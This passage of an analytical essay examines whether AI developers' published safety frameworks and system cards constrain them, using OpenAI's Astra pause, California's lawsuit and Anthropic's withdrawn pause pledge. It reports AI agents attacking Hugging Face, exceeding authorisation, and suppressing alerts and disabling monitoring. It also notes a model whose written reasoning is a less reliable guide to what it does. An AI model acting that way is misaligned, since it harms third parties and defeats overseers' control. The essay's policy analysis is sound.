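| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that a coming model, Astra, is Critical, and pauses internal work that does not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its work on models |
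| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |

OpenAI's statement of 7 August, first reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), supports the idea that the framework mattered. OpenAI used the framework's category less than two weeks after critics had publicly asked about it. A company with no published threshold could have simply said that it took security seriously. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to publicly slow a model because of cybersecurity.

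But the attack could explain the slowdown even if the framework had no effect. A company that has lost control of hundreds of agents has good reason to pause and investigate, whatever it has promised. OpenAI itself connects the two-week pause in training to the attack and says it used the time to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. The framework better explains the extra security around Astra, which followed internal tests of the model's capabilities, though OpenAI may have judged those tests more cautiously because the attack had just happened.

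Anthropic also publishes a framework with thresholds. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies had published promises, but only OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, paused. Two companies are too few to prove anything, and both were preparing to go public, which may have affected how they wanted to look.

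Whatever the cause, some of the changes affected practice as well as documents. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI describes a new alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it, and monitoring of everything such models do. Outsiders mostly can't verify these claims.

OpenAI also released Astra despite reporting a weakness in it. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing, which makes it harder to monitor, although in OpenAI's tests it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions. The release may have been reasonable on balance, but it is evidence against the idea that a developer will hold back any model whose faults it would be embarrassed to describe.

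### The shelved model

In late September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI had not released the model, so no outsider can have influenced this decision by reading its system card. If disclosure played a part, it was because OpenAI anticipated how those test results would look in print. That is possible, since violations at larger water utilities also began to fall before any of them had sent out a report.

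Several other events could also explain this, however. In the week before the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI's had publicly agreed. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight.

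California's subpoena cannot have been a cause, because the state served it on 29 September, a day after the newspaper's story. But the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) shows that a formal investigation had been open since August. The simplest explanation is that the model did badly in a test at a time when OpenAI could not risk another incident.

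### When published findings become evidence

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it was breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

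Few people who pay for ChatGPT are likely to have read what OpenAI wrote about its test environments, but the state can still use those statements against the company, much as a lawyer could use the claim on a filter's box that it removes 99 per cent of lead. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, which could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If the state wins, other developers will have a strong reason to make their conduct match their published assurances, or to publish vaguer ones.

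The lawsuit also gives developers a reason not to publish unfavorable findings. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state cites two findings OpenAI itself published. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another company might advise against publishing anything similar.

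But the state also attacks OpenAI for saying too little. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests but has not described every incident in detail. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports. The lesson other developers take from the case will depend on whether the court gives OpenAI any credit for what it has disclosed.

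### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

A developer can revise an inconvenient promise instead of keeping it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers' safety practices, urged Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments.

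The company in the earlier example expects a new model to bring in $500 million a year, so a three-month pause would cost it about $125 million. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that it will have to pause, keeping the pledge costs it about $25 million on average. It therefore has a financial incentive to drop the pledge unless the criticism for doing so would cost it more.

The episode is therefore evidence against relying on published promises, but the pledge may still have had some effect. Anthropic may have built some safeguards earlier to avoid having to pause, though outsiders can't observe whether it did. A company also has little reason to remove a promise that it doesn't expect to constrain it. SB 53 had made such promises legally binding less than two months earlier, which may have made a strict promise seem riskier, though the reported reason for the removal was competition.

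The Future of Life Institute also wants Anthropic and OpenAI to put measurable thresholds in their frameworks. A numerical threshold would have left less room for dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, though a developer can rewrite a number too. The institute also advises OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body whose judgement OpenAI cited to defend that release.

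### Documents for show

Some critics call it "safetywashing" when a company publishes safety documents mainly to look responsible. Such documents can commit people to very little. For example, Alibaba has announced a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up about a fifth of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined. But the models' cards and licences do not mention the policy, and most of the Qwen models have a standard open-source licence that lets people use them for almost anything. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy is enforceable, and developers usually cannot monitor what people do with models they have downloaded.

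Documents could also do harm by making stricter rules seem unnecessary. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls it a very light-touch bill that relies on transparency and is much narrower than SB 1047. But the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before SB 53 existed, so it would be wrong to say that disclosure displaced the stricter bill.

A safety document can constrain the company that wrote it, even if the company published it for show, as long as the document is specific and someone keeps a copy. OpenAI may have hoped that the Preparedness Framework would make it look careful, but Calvin and Johnston still quoted it against the company after the attack on Hugging Face.

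### Will system cards get worse?

System cards may deteriorate unless somebody works to prevent it, for several reasons. Developers may hand more of the writing to AI models before those models can write more than a passable card. They may also test earlier versions of a model instead of the one they release. If new models come out faster, outsiders will have less time to check each card. Developers will also guard their methods more closely, so more of the argument in a card may rest on private information.

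The most serious reason is that developers may have more to hide. As models become more dangerous, a developer that wants to call the risk low will have to misrepresent the evidence more. Governments will also be more willing to intervene if they think the risk is high, which makes an honest card more damaging to the developer when it matters most. A misleading card could even keep the developer's own employees from objecting.

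Other changes could improve the cards. AI models can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than people can, and developers may put more effort into documents that governments take seriously. Nobody knows which effects will be stronger. So far, cards have become much longer, but some companies now leave out facts they used to give.

If cards are likely to get worse, careful outside readers become more valuable. They can check whether a card's conclusions follow from its premises, look for obvious errors, and ask whether something else could explain a good result, such as the model recognising that it was being tested. They can also consult the people who know most about each part of a card, for instance by asking a test's designers how they interpret the developer's results. When a developer relies on private evidence, readers can press for that evidence to be shown to an evaluator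 the developer trusts, and remain sceptical until it is.

But outside criticism can discourage disclosure. A developer that admits to a mistake in its training gives critics something to attack, while a rival that publishes nothing may escape notice. Suppose a poor card costs $0.5 million to produce and a good one $2.5 million, and that critics cost a developer $0.5 million in lost business even if its card is good. The table adds up both costs for three ways critics might behave.

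| What the developer publishes | Critics cost a poor card $3m and silence $1m | Critics cost a poor card $3m and silence $5m | Critics cost a poor card $1m and silence $5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card | $1m | $5m | $5m |
| A poor card | $3.5m | $3.5m | $1.5m |
| A good card | $3m | $3m | $3m |

In the first column, critics concentrate on the cards they can read, so a developer does best by publishing nothing. A developer produces a good card only in the second column, where critics attack developers for poor cards but attack them more for publishing none. Critics can do this by asking the rival, by name, whether it made the same mistake. The critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro did something similar when they attacked Google first for having no card and then for publishing one that was too short.

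SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish information about catastrophic risk, but they can still say nothing about other harms.

### A study that could settle the matter

The water studies could estimate the effect of disclosure because the law required larger utilities to do more with their reports than smaller ones. SB 53 similarly imposes its heavier publishing duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. Researchers could compare how developers above and below that threshold changed after January 2026.

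The outcome measured should be one that developers do not report themselves. An outside evaluator could send the same secret set of harmful requests to each developer's models from 2025 and 2026 and record how often the models comply. If that rate fell more at large developers than at smaller ones, that would be evidence that the law had made the large developers' models safer.

There are far too few developers for this comparison. Suppose the average model complies with 10 per cent of the requests, and the rule cuts this by a third, about as much as wider publication seems to have cut water violations. Suppose also that the change in compliance has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across developers. Researchers would need about 36 developers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. With five in each group, the margin of error would be about seven points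 either way, twice the size of the effect. Baker and colleagues had data on 46,900 water systems, whereas the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies. Testing more models from each company would not help much, because a company's models share staff and methods.

SB 53 might cover almost no developers with revenue under $500 million, because it applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much training takes about 69 million hours of chip time and costs about $140 million. Few companies with revenue under $500 million can spend that on one model.

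Even with enough developers, the comparison would have other weaknesses. Many large developers published frameworks and cards before the law required them to, so the law may have changed little for them. The same revenue threshold also determines who can be fined for breaking their own framework, so the study would measure the combined effect of fines and publication. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the state's yearly reports on critical safety incidents, which start in 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined figures, so researchers could not tell which developer had which incident.

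Researchers could study more developers on a site such as Hugging Face. The site could require a full account of risks and tests for any model above a certain number of downloads, and researchers could compare models just above and just below that number. That would give them hundreds of developers, but mostly small ones, whose response might be a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google would do.

For the largest developers, it would be better to randomise the tests instead of the companies. Suppose ten developers each run 100 safety tests on every new model, and a lottery picks 50 whose results must go in the system card. The developer's own staff see all 100. If the next model improves more on the published tests than on the others, the difference is due to publication, since the developer measured both sets. The evaluator would have to check the improvement with new questions, since a developer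 could train its model on the old ones. A fix for a published problem might also improve the unpublished results, which would make the effect of publication look smaller. The lottery would also have to use tests of things that SB 53 does not cover, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.
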